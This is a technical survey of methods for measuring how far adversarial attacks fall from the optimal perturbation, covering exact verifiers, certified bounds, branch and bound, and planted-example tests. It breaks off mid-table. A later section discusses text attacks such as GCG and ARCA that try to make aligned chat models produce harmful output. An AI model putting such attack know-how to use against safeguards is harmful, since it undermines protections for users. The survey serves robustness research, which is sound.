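A task set entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, so most teams were willing to be scored on residual networks with a few million parameters. The table lists the networks that the teams faced, and a tool that ran out of time on a task scored nothing for it. Some tasks were also easier than the size of the network implies. For example, the VGG-16 tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them.

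The transformers show that architecture can matter more than size. They had only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, and the permitted change was 1/255. But they contain non-ReLU operations that a solver can't handle just by choosing between two linear pieces. The test set also excluded images that PGD had successfully attacked or that a simple bound had already proved robust, so only undecided cases remained.

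Finding d* by bisection is harder than solving a competition task because it requires checking several values of ε instead of one, and the last few lie very close to d*. There the true margin between proof and counterexample is almost zero, so a small error in the verifier's bounds leaves the result undecided. Competition time limits are also short. The limits for a task set could total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per task for 100 tasks, compared with up to two hours per image for Marro and Lombardi. A network on which a verifier settles most tasks at a fixed ε may therefore still be too large for computing exact gaps.

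The verifier can be wrong. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists depends on the verifier's code being correct and on how it handles rounding. A false proof would put the reference optimum too high and make the attack's gap look too small. VNN-COMP subtracts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. Some entrants are not complete verifiers. In 2025, one tool sometimes relied on sampling, without a proof, to report that no counterexample existed, and another included a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

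Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the next round would be held on 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, so the 2025 networks may no longer represent the limit of what solvers can handle.

### How far results on small networks carry over

A large gap on a small network is relevant to other networks in one respect, because it proves that the attack can miss the optimum even on an easy problem. A small gap is harder to generalise. Carlini and colleagues limit their findings to the networks and inputs they tested, and Marro and Lombardi say that theirs are not guaranteed to hold for other data or other defended models. Five of Marro and Lombardi's six architectures have a single hidden layer, so their study provides almost no evidence about the effect of depth.

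Exact measurements may also make attacks look closer to optimal than they generally are. Solvers finish soonest when few units are undecided, which means that the network is close to linear around the input, and even FGSM can be optimal on a linear model. Gradients may therefore be most reliable on the networks and images that a solver can handle. Larger networks with many undecided units could have more local minima where an attack gets stuck.

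The only direct check of this idea did not support it. Reluplex solved more than twice as many ℓ∞ cases on the adversarially trained network as on the plain one. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network behaved more linearly, so they counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example. They found no statistically significant difference between the networks, and the attack's average gap was the same on both. However, the check covered only two very small networks, and it counted only the ReLUs that switched, while a solver's workload depends on every ReLU that could switch.

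The ranking of attacks generalizes less well than the other results. A different attack ranked first on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the networks were similar in size and the same researchers attacked them with the same programs.

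## Bracketing the optimum when exact solving is too slow

A complete verifier that runs out of time may still have proved that no adversarial example exists within some smaller distance L. This distance is a certified lower bound on d*. Incomplete verifiers produce only such bounds, but they are much faster and can handle larger networks. An attack on the same input returns a distance U at which an adversarial example does exist, so d* lies between L and U. The attack's gap is largest when d* equals L, which gives

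gap = (U − d*) / d* ≤ (U − L) / L

With L = 0.20 and U = 0.26, the gap is at most 30%. The true gap depends on where d* lies between the two:

| True d* | Attack's gap | How far L falls short of d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.23 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.26 | 0% | 23% |

A narrow bracket therefore proves that the attack is close to optimal, but a wide one may result from a weak attack, a loose bound or both. A better attack can show that the original attack is at least partly responsible. If another attack returns 0.23 on this input, the original attack's gap is at least 13%.

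If the verifier can't certify any distance for an input, L is zero and the limit is infinite for that input, which makes the mean over all inputs infinite too. The median stays finite as long as this happens for fewer than half of the inputs.

### How a relaxation gives a lower bound

In the relaxed linear program that Tjeng and colleagues' solver starts from, the constraints on an undecided ReLU unit with input z, limits l and u, and output h amount to

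h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The permitted outputs form a triangle that contains the true ReLU function. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains that this is enough for a proof because, if nothing in the larger, relaxed set changes the predicted class, nothing in the true set does either.

Many fast verifiers don't solve the linear program at all. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe them as variants of one procedure, which tests a distance r as follows:

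1. Compute limits l and u for the input of every unit, layer by layer, over all inputs within r of x.
2. Replace each undecided unit with one line above its output and one line below. The upper line is the third inequality above, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1.
3. Write the margin f_y − f_j as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Substitute the upper line where the weight is negative and the lower line where it is positive, so that the result can only be too low.
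4. Repeat the substitution through the earlier layers until only the network's input remains. The margin is now at least A · x' + b for every permitted input x', where A is a list of weights and b a constant.
5. For the ℓ∞ norm, the lowest value of this expression is A · x + b − r‖A‖₁. If it is positive for every wrong class j, the distance r is certified.

A binary search over r then finds the largest distance that the procedure can certify, and that is L.

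A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how the bound can fall short. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the inputs, and let the margin be

f = 0.6 − h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(δ₁ + δ₂, 0) and h₂ = max(δ₁ − δ₂, 0)

If each change is at most r, the input of each hidden unit lies between −2r and 2r, so the upper line gives h ≤ z/2 + r. Substituting this for both units gives f ≥ 0.6 − δ₁ − 2r, and δ₁ ≤ r, so f ≥ 0.6 − 3r. The procedure therefore certifies every r below 0.20, and L = 0.20. In the real network, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2r, so the true smallest distance is 0.30. An attack that returns 0.30 is optimal, but the bracket only shows that its gap is at most 50%.

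Solving the linear program exactly would not help here. At δ = (0.2, 0), both units actually output 0.2, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs of 0.3, which reduces the margin to zero.

### Tightening the bound with branch and bound

Branch and bound removes this error by splitting undecided units into cases, as the mixed-integer solver does. Once a unit is fixed as "on" (output z) or "off" (output 0), it no longer needs the triangle, and the verifier can drop any case in which the margin is certainly positive. On the small network at r = 0.25, the search goes like this:

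| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | −0.15 | undecided |
| Unit 1 off | 0.10 | proved |
| Unit 1 on | −0.15 | undecided |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 on | 0.10 | proved |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 0.10 | proved |

The three proved cases cover every permitted input, so L rises from 0.20 to at least 0.25. The same splits work for any r below 0.30, so L rises to 0.30 and the bracket closes. A real network usually has too many cases to finish, so the researcher has to stop early and accept a bracket.

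*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the method works for any network with a suitable bounding function, not only ReLU networks. Much of the later progress came from computing the bounds faster. Splitting a unit adds a constraint, such as δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0 in the "on" case of unit 1. The layer-by-layer substitution could not fully use these constraints, so verifiers called a slow linear-programming solver instead. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built the constraints into the substitution. Its method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition.

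### How much of the bracket is the relaxation's fault

Salman and colleagues asked whether fast verifiers give loose bounds because they solve the relaxed problem only roughly, or because the relaxation itself is loose. They solved the relaxed problem exactly, including a separate linear program for each bound on each hidden unit. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines, so they measured distances on only ten images per data set. They used PGD with a binary search over the perturbation size to find the upper end of the bracket.

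They report the difference between the two distances as a percentage of PGD's distance. The table converts their medians to percentages of the lower bound, so each figure is the largest gap that PGD could have:

| Network and training | Fast bound | Relaxation solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, normal | 224% | 159% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 111% | 80% |
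| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 42% | 36% |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 units, adversarial | 549% | 377% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, normal | 98% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial | 53% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 112% | 76% |

Solving the relaxation exactly narrowed the bracket by between a sixth and two fifths. Salman and colleagues call the remaining gap a barrier because no verifier that relaxes each layer separately can narrow it further. Certified training gave the narrowest bracket on the small MNIST network but not on the CIFAR-10 one.

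These distances alone don't show how much of the remaining width comes from PGD. Marro and Lombardi's exact measurements on other small networks suggest that PGD contributes a minor part, since its mean distance there was 11% to 20% above the optimum. If so, most of a 159% bracket would come from the relaxation.

Salman and colleagues also measured error rates at fixed perturbation sizes, and there the two causes can be separated. They trained four MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, using certified training at a different ε for each, and the mixed-integer solver settled every image:

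| ε | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in truth | Not certified by the exact relaxation | Points missed by PGD | Points lost to the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 1.06 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 1.32 | 0.45 |

At ε = 0.2 and above, PGD caused most of the difference, so the relaxation is not always the main reason a bracket is wide.

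Adversarial training gave a very different result on the same architecture. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 15.86% of images, while the exact relaxation left 61.59% uncertified. With a limit of one hour per image, the mixed-integer solver could only bound the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%. Of the 45.7-point gap between PGD and the relaxation, at least 27.2 points therefore come from the relaxation's looseness and at least 0.4 from errors PGD missed. The solver's bounds don't determine how the other 18.1 points divide between these two causes.

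Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. The relaxation bounds each unit without accounting for how units in the same layer vary together, errors in early layers widen the bounds in later ones, and every undecided unit adds its own error. A verifier that improves on any of these can get past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) did so with a tighter relaxation of single units, and its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible algorithm of the older type. Branch and bound gets past the barrier by removing undecided units one at a time. The widths Salman and colleagues measured in 2019 therefore do not limit current verifiers.

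### Attacked and certified accuracy at a fixed size

Papers more often report accuracy at one perturbation size than distances. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to change. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that no attack can succeed. True robust accuracy lies between them, and

attacked accuracy − certified accuracy = share of inputs on which the attack may have failed

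Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, give the counts for eight networks on all 10,000 test images of each data set. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps from 500 random starts, against every wrong class. They also ran AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's 2020 combination of attacks. They then tried to certify the surviving images with α,β-CROWN.

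| Network | ε | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference (points) | Most vulnerable images the attacks can have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 82.18% | 81.71% | 0.47 | 3% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 73.62% | 67.46% | 6.16 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 48.99% | 47.48% | 1.51 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 52.30% | 49.65% | 2.65 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 53.49% | 44.35% | 9.14 | 31% |
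| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 21.07% | 9.00% | 12.07 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 50.15% | 50.15% | 0 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 22.44% | 22.43% | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that every undecided image is vulnerable. On network B, the attacks succeeded on 2,271 images and left 616 undecided, so they missed at most 616 of 2,887 vulnerable images, or 21%. On network F, more than half of the images that survived the attacks were undecided, so the attacked accuracy of 21% could be more than twice the true accuracy.

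Networks G and H come from certified training and the other six from adversarial training. For G, the difference of zero proves that the attacks found every vulnerable image, but not that their perturbations were the smallest possible. The same attacks may also do worse on networks whose training did not make certification easy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified and AutoAttack accuracy for the same seven-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with ε ranging from 1/255 to 0.3. Subtracting the first from the second gives the undecided share for each network. This share depends on the verifier. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares networks on CIFAR-10 using CROWN, an incomplete verifier, and treats accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what a complete verifier could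 certify. Its undecided share therefore also includes images that a complete verifier might have settled easily.

### Searching the undecided images for missed adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many of the undecided images were vulnerable. Their method, BaB-Attack, adapts branch and bound to look for adversarial examples. It searches over which ReLU units are on and which are off, whereas gradient attacks search over inputs. Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the lowest margin exactly.

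A verifier usually splits the case with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An attack needs to go deep, because it finds adversarial examples in cases where most or all of the units are fixed. BaB-Attack therefore splits several units at once and computes the bounds for all the resulting cases together on a graphics processor. It discards every case with a positive bound and randomly selects some of the others to split again, favouring those with the lowest bounds. A mixed-integer solver searches the most promising cases, which are much easier to solve than the original problem because many units are already fixed.

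BaB-Attack also keeps a collection of inputs that PGD, a faster attack, has pushed close to the decision boundary but not across it. If nearly all of them (for example, 90%) have a certain unit on, BaB-Attack fixes that unit as on and searches a smaller space. A separate search starts from one of these near misses, keeps most units as they are, and uses the solver to find the best setting for the units whose states differ across the collection. Any improved near miss goes back into the collection.

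Zhang and colleagues compared BaB-Attack with a general mixed-integer solver on the undecided images, with eight processor cores and a limit of one hour for each. The times below are averages over the runs that finished before the limit:

| Network | Undecided images | Found by general solver | Mean time | Found by BaB-Attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
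| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 undecided images, or just under 3%. Its success rate was 43% on network A and at most 5% on the others. Running more input-space attacks hardly helped. FAB found nothing even with many more steps than usual, and a stronger version of AutoAttack found two examples, both on network A. Square, which uses random search instead of gradients, found the most, with seven.

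The search from near misses contributed most on network B. Choosing cases by their bounds found six adversarial examples. Also fixing the commonly shared units raised this to ten, while adding the near-miss search instead raised it to 31. So the gradient attacks had often come close to a region containing an adversarial example but could not reach it by following the gradient.

The 88 successes prove that gradient attacks miss vulnerable images even with hundreds of random starts, but they change the accuracy figures very little. On network B, attacked accuracy falls from 73.62% to 73.30%. The original attacks missed between 1.4% and 21% of that network's vulnerable images, a wide range because 584 images are still undecided. BaB-Attack could in principle decide these by covering every case, but Zhang and colleagues designed it to find adversarial examples quickly and stopped it long before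 it had covered them all.

BaB-Attack can take minutes per image, while gradient attacks take seconds. "A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks" therefore recommends running faster attacks first and using BaB-Attack only on the images where they fail. It also says the method isn't meant for large vision models that verifiers can't handle. α,β-CROWN now includes BaB-Attack.

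### A bound from the gradient direction

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to get both ends of the bracket from a single cheap search, for the ℓ2 norm. Their method computes the gradient of the margin at x and follows it in a straight line until it reaches the decision boundary. It does this for each wrong class and keeps the shortest distance, t. Since t reaches the boundary, d* is at most t. Brau and colleagues prove that if x is close enough to the boundary, d* also can't be much smaller:

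t / ρ < d* ≤ t, with ρ between √2 and 2

The factor ρ allows for two errors. The gradient at x may differ by an angle α from the shortest direction to the boundary, and the boundary may not be flat. The proof assumes that, near the boundary's closest point to x, the boundary deviates from a flat surface by less than cos(2α) times d*. A straight line along the gradient then reaches the boundary within ρd*, where ρ = (1 + cos 2α) / cos α = 2 cos α. Setting ρ ≈ 1.461 balances the two errors and gives the largest region in which Brau and colleagues can guarantee the result. The gap of t is then less than about 46%.

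The guarantee holds only within a distance σ of the boundary. For ρ ≈ 1.461, σ is at least about 0.135 times the ratio of the smallest gradient length near the boundary to the largest second derivative there, so it is large for a nearly linear classifier but may be tiny for a strongly curved one. The proof also requires the classifier to be infinitely differentiable, its boundary to be bounded, and its gradient never to be zero on the boundary. ReLU networks don't meet the first condition because they have kinks. Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function could stand in for the network in practice, but a smooth function that closely follows a kink has a very large second derivative there, which makes the guaranteed σ very small.

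Nobody can easily compute σ for a general deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from data. They used a penalty attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's, with up to 10,000 steps for each penalty weight, to get a reference distance for each image. Their estimate of σ is the smallest reference distance at which t was more than ρ times as large:

| Data set | Mean reference distance | Mean t | Estimated σ |
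|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.33 | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.62 | 3.67 | 0.58 |

The estimated σ is well below the mean reference distance on all four data sets, so the bound doesn't cover a typical image. On CIFAR-10, the mean t is more than twice the mean reference distance, which is outside even the loosest version of the guarantee. The reference distances also come from an attack and may be too large, which would make t look closer to optimal than it is and could cause σ to be overestimated.

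As a further check, Brau and colleagues ran DDN, DeepFool, PGD and a single-step gradient attack with the perturbation limited to t / 1.461. If the estimates of σ were right, no attack could succeed on an image within σ of the boundary. None did on MNIST or GTSRB. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 had one success each according to the paper's text, but one in total according to a figure caption. Even one success shows that an estimated σ was too large, so t / ρ isn't a certified lower bound unless someone proves a value of σ for the network.

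## Testing attacks on problems with a known solution

A verifier often cannot determine whether an image has an adversarial example nearby. If an attack then finds none, researchers cannot tell whether it missed one or none exists. They can avoid this uncertainty by building a network that is guaranteed to misclassify some input close to x, then running the attack on x. If the attack finds neither that input nor any other adversarial example, they know without a solver that it has failed.

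The result is a failure rate, the share of such problems on which the attack finds nothing. It doesn't measure how much larger the attack's perturbations are than necessary. A planted example at distance r proves only that the smallest adversarial distance, d*, is at most r, and a closer example may exist. If a minimum-norm attack returns a larger distance d, its gap is at least (d − r) / r. With a planted example at 8/255, an attack that returns 10/255 has a gap of at least 25%. An attack that returns 7/255 has found a closer example than the planted one, but its gap is still unknown.

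### Planting an adversarial example in a defended network

Researchers who propose a defence normally attack it themselves and report how much accuracy survives. A robust network and a weak attack produce the same high figure. To tell them apart, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed the binarization test, which replaces the last layer of the defended network. For each test image x, it works as follows:

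1. Draw random "inner" points that lie closer to x than ε, and add x itself. Draw one or more "boundary" points at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Run all these points through every layer of the network except the last, and record the outputs, called features.
3. Train a new last layer, a linear classifier with two classes, to separate the features of the inner points from those of the boundary points.
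4. Check that the new layer classifies all of them correctly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on x against the modified network, with the same ε.

Step 4 guarantees that each boundary point is an adversarial example for x. The modified network puts x in the inner class and the boundary points in the other class, and the boundary points are within the permitted distance.

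The modified network keeps all the other layers of the defended network, so anything in those layers that obstructs the attack, such as gradient masking, remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original logits, because very large or very small logits can make a weak attack fail.

The experiments used 512 CIFAR-10 images, ε = 8/255 for all but one defence, and in most cases 999 inner points and one boundary point. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack passes if it scores at least 0.95. With 512 images, the sampling error at that score is about one percentage point. The experiments took about 2,500 GPU-hours in total.

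### Setting the difficulty

The boundary points are guaranteed solutions, but they are rarely the only ones. Suppose the features consist of a single number, which is at most 0.6 for every inner point and 1.0 for the boundary point. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 separates them. If the threshold is 0.8, every permitted input whose feature exceeds 0.8 is adversarial. Raising it to 0.9996 means the attack has to find an input whose feature almost equals or exceeds that of the boundary point. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the equivalent of the higher threshold, which makes the test hard.

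Adding inner points also makes the test harder, because the new layer has to classify more of the region around x correctly, while adding boundary points makes it easier by creating more solutions.

To measure the difficulty, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a random attack that tries points within the permitted distance. Even a small adversarial region can be easy to hit by chance. If 0.5% of the permitted region is adversarial, 200 random points will include at least one adversarial example 63% of the time. A gradient attack that scores 0.65 on such a problem is barely better than random sampling.

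They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. If it never does, the attack has failed the test. If it does, its score must also be well above the random attack's, since otherwise the test has become too easy to be informative.

On one defence, they varied the position of the new decision boundary and compared three attacks. On the original network, the defence's robust accuracy was 32.32% under the PGD attack from its original evaluation, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. Moving the boundary closer to the planted point made the test harder. The scores of PGD and APGD fell along with the random attack's, while FAB, the strongest of the three, still scored 1.0.

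### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken all but two of the defences, so the test result was a prediction only for those two.

One of these two defences, which trained a network under the guidance of a teacher network, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its designers' attack scored 0.04, so it missed a guaranteed adversarial example on 96% of images. It failed because a programming error in the evaluation code let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change, which made the network behave differently while under attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

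The other defence added a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must fool both the classifier and the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues test such defences twice. The regular test plants an example that the detector accepts. An attack that doesn't account for the detector might still pass, because a detector tuned for the original task may reject very little in the modified one. The inverted test therefore plants an example that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find a misclassified input that triggers the detector. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

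Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack aimed away from the class the network predicted instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistake on images it had misclassified. The test can't reveal this error because the modified network always classifies x correctly. In the other, the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder.

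All 13 original evaluations were too weak, so we cannot tell from them how often the test fails a sound evaluation. The stronger attacks that broke the defences give some indication, since nine passed the test and four failed, although those four had also greatly reduced the measured robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that even better attacks exist for these four defences. Another possible explanation is that the planted examples were harder to find than the natural ones.

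A failed test proves that the attack missed adversarial examples on the modified network, which is strong evidence against the published robustness figure but doesn't prove that the defence is weak. A pass removes one reason for doubt, but the attack may still miss adversarial examples on the original network, whose last layer is different and may have far more than two classes. The test also needs changes for networks that don't end in a linear layer, and may be impossible for some, such as classifiers based on generative models.

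### Networks trained to hide their adversarial examples

The binarization test leaves most of the network unchanged. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained whole networks around planted adversarial examples, which they tried to make as hard to find as possible, in order to test verifiers. If a verifier certifies a network as robust around an input that has a known adversarial example, the verifier has a bug.

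The test uses 26 small purpose-built networks with nine architectures. The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, with random labels from two classes, and the perturbation limit ε is 0.2 or 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each network has ten inputs with a planted adversarial example and ten without. Each planted example changes every number in the input by 98% to 100% of ε, up or down at random, so it lies near a corner of the permitted region.

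Training then combines two opposing goals. One part of the loss pushes the network to misclassify the planted points. This part falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01 in logits, because Zhou and colleagues found that a larger lead makes the planted points easier to find. The other part is adversarial training against PGD.

Adversarial training normally uses only the latest attack results. Here, this made the network forget earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the results of the last 300 rounds together. In a comparison across four network settings, training on only the latest results hid no examples. The average number of hidden examples was between 5.8 and 10 out of ten with the limit on the lead, and between 0 and 1.2 without it.

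They then searched for the planted examples with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. The table counts the inputs on which neither attack found any adversarial example:

| Architecture | Networks | Planted examples | Missed by both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one to three convolutional layers | 12 | 120 | 106 |
| Convolutional with average pooling | 4 | 40 | 20 |
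| Convolutional with tanh or sigmoid units | 4 | 40 | 29 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 40 | 31 |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 26 | 260 | 206 |

The combined attacks therefore missed 79% of the planted examples, despite a search budget far larger than that of a normal evaluation. The published benchmark keeps only the 206 missed examples, so PGD and AutoAttack score zero on it by design. The benchmark shows whether a new attack finds examples that those two missed, but comparing the new attack's success rate with theirs would be unfair.

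Verifiers, which search more systematically, did not do much better within 100 seconds per input. Several found adversarial examples for at least half of the inputs, averaged over the two sigmoid networks, but none found them for more than a quarter of the inputs on any other architecture.

For two networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the distance from each planted example to the nearest correctly classified point. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.00026 on a network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 on one with ε = 0.2, so the planted examples lie in tiny pockets. In 75 dimensions, a cube extending 0.00073 in each direction fills about one part in 10¹⁸³ of a region extending 0.2, so a random start has essentially no chance of landing inside it. The real pockets may be larger than such a cube, since the estimate measures only the distance to the nearest edge.

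Such thin margins create a numerical risk. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample very close to the boundary can change class with the details of floating-point arithmetic. The competition's organisers check each submitted input exactly, but do not penalise errors of up to 0.0001 in the network's outputs. A planted example should therefore be checked with the same software and hardware that will run the attack.

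SoundnessBench is also relevant to exact reference optima, because it exposed false proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two used the same software library, which contained a wrong assumption about average pooling that its developers have since corrected.

The verification competitions have used a version of SoundnessBench since 2025. The 2026 round also included problems made from random logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, and an input that violates the property exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The correct answer is therefore known whether or not a solution exists, whereas a planted example can only prove that one exists. The solvable problems are enough for testing an attack, because an attack has to produce an actual input and so can't falsely report success.

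### Are planted examples harder to find than natural ones?

How hard these problems are for an attack depends on how they are made. SoundnessBench is an extreme case because its training process removes the adversarial examples PGD can find and leaves only those it misses. Natural networks aren't selected against one particular attack in this way, except in part through adversarial training. The 79% miss rate therefore doesn't show how often PGD fails on an ordinary classifier, and PGD missed much less often in Tjeng and colleagues' exact measurements.

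The binarization test can be too easy or too hard. The flawed evaluation that passed because even random guessing usually succeeded shows that planted examples can be too easy to find. The four attacks that broke real defences but failed the test suggest that planted examples can also be too hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues consider an overly easy test more dangerous because it gives false confidence in a weak attack, so they start from the hardest version.

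BaB-Attack found natural adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, so tests with planted examples represent a real problem, even if they make it look more common than it is. A score on these tests is most useful for comparing attacks on the same test or for exposing a broken attack.

### The same test for language models

Attacks on language models change text, which is made up of tokens (words or parts of words). An attack can't move gradually from one token to another as it can between pixel intensities, and it is limited by the number of tokens it may choose rather than by perturbation size. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that the text attacks of the time mostly failed to make chat models produce harmful output, either because the models were robust or because the attacks were too weak.

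To find out which, the researchers built problems with known solutions on GPT-2, a small language model. They used exhaustive search, or a million random samples where there were too many possibilities, to find short texts that made the model produce a particular rare but harmless continuation. The attack then had to produce the same continuation with any text of the permitted length. The eight sets of problems allowed between 2 and 20 tokens, and the frequency of the target was fixed at one in a million. The table shows the share of problems that two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, solved. A perfect attack would score 100% in every row:

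| Tokens the attack could choose | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Both attacks use the model's gradients. The last row comes closest to an optimality gap. On 69% of problems, ARCA still failed with ten times as many tokens as a known solution. If the number of tokens counts as the size of the change, ARCA was more than 900% above the optimum in those runs.

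These failures show that the attacks were too weak to measure robustness, at least on this task. GPT-2 should also be easier to attack than an aligned chat model, so the attacks are even less likely to succeed on chat models. The paper conjectures that a better text attack might succeed against aligned models, and proposes that future attacks at least pass this test before anyone relies on them.

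### Text attacks since 2025

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) made the closest later measurement, testing how well text search methods recover a hidden input from a model's output. They fed random sequences of one to ten tokens to a language model with 33 million parameters and gave each method the full set of next-token logits. The loss measures how far a candidate's logits are from the target logits, so the original input has zero loss and is a known optimum. No other input reached zero in their experiments, so this optimum is apparently unique.

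Skapars and colleagues compared their own method, SODA, with four older ones, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack designed for aligned language models. They tuned the settings of each method and limited GCG and ARCA to about the same worst-case running time as SODA:

| Method | Whole input recovered | Tokens correct and in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% |
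| PIA | 19.7% | 30.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% |

The older methods missed the known optimum at least four times out of five, which means that much of their failure came from the search rather than the problem. SODA's success rate also falls quickly as inputs get longer, from 98.5% for five tokens to 13.6% for ten. On a model with 3 billion parameters and a larger vocabulary, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none with nine or ten tokens.

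The share of correct tokens is only a rough measure of how close an attack came to the solution, because an input with most tokens right can still have a high loss. Recovering one exact input is also harder than an ordinary attack, in which many texts may produce the desired output, so GCG's 11.8% is not an estimate of its success rate in ordinary attacks.

Skapars and colleagues also use known success rates to interpret a failed search. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so if it finds nothing, they conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produces the output. That conclusion depends on how likely such an input was to exist before the search. A 50% chance drops to 9% after the search fails, but a 90% chance drops only to 47%. The same calculation applies to an image attack that fails on a defended network, provided its success rate is the same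 for natural examples as for planted ones.

*TROPT* (2026), a software framework for text search methods, says that measuring their progress is challenging and critical, and ranks them across inputs and models. Such a ranking shows which method does best but not how far it is from the optimum. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how close text attacks come to a known optimum on a current aligned chat model. Exhaustive search, which provided the solutions for GPT-2, would take far more computation on such a model.

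## Scoring an attack against the best of a pool

Exact solvers, certified bounds and planted examples rarely give a precise gap for an ordinary image classifier. The remaining option is to run many attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each input. This best-of-pool reference is still an upper bound on the true smallest distance d*, but it is at least as close to d* as any single attack's result in the pool. AttackBench scores attacks against this reference.

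### One minimum for each input

In this invented example, two attacks run on four inputs that the model classifies correctly. The unit of distance doesn't matter.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
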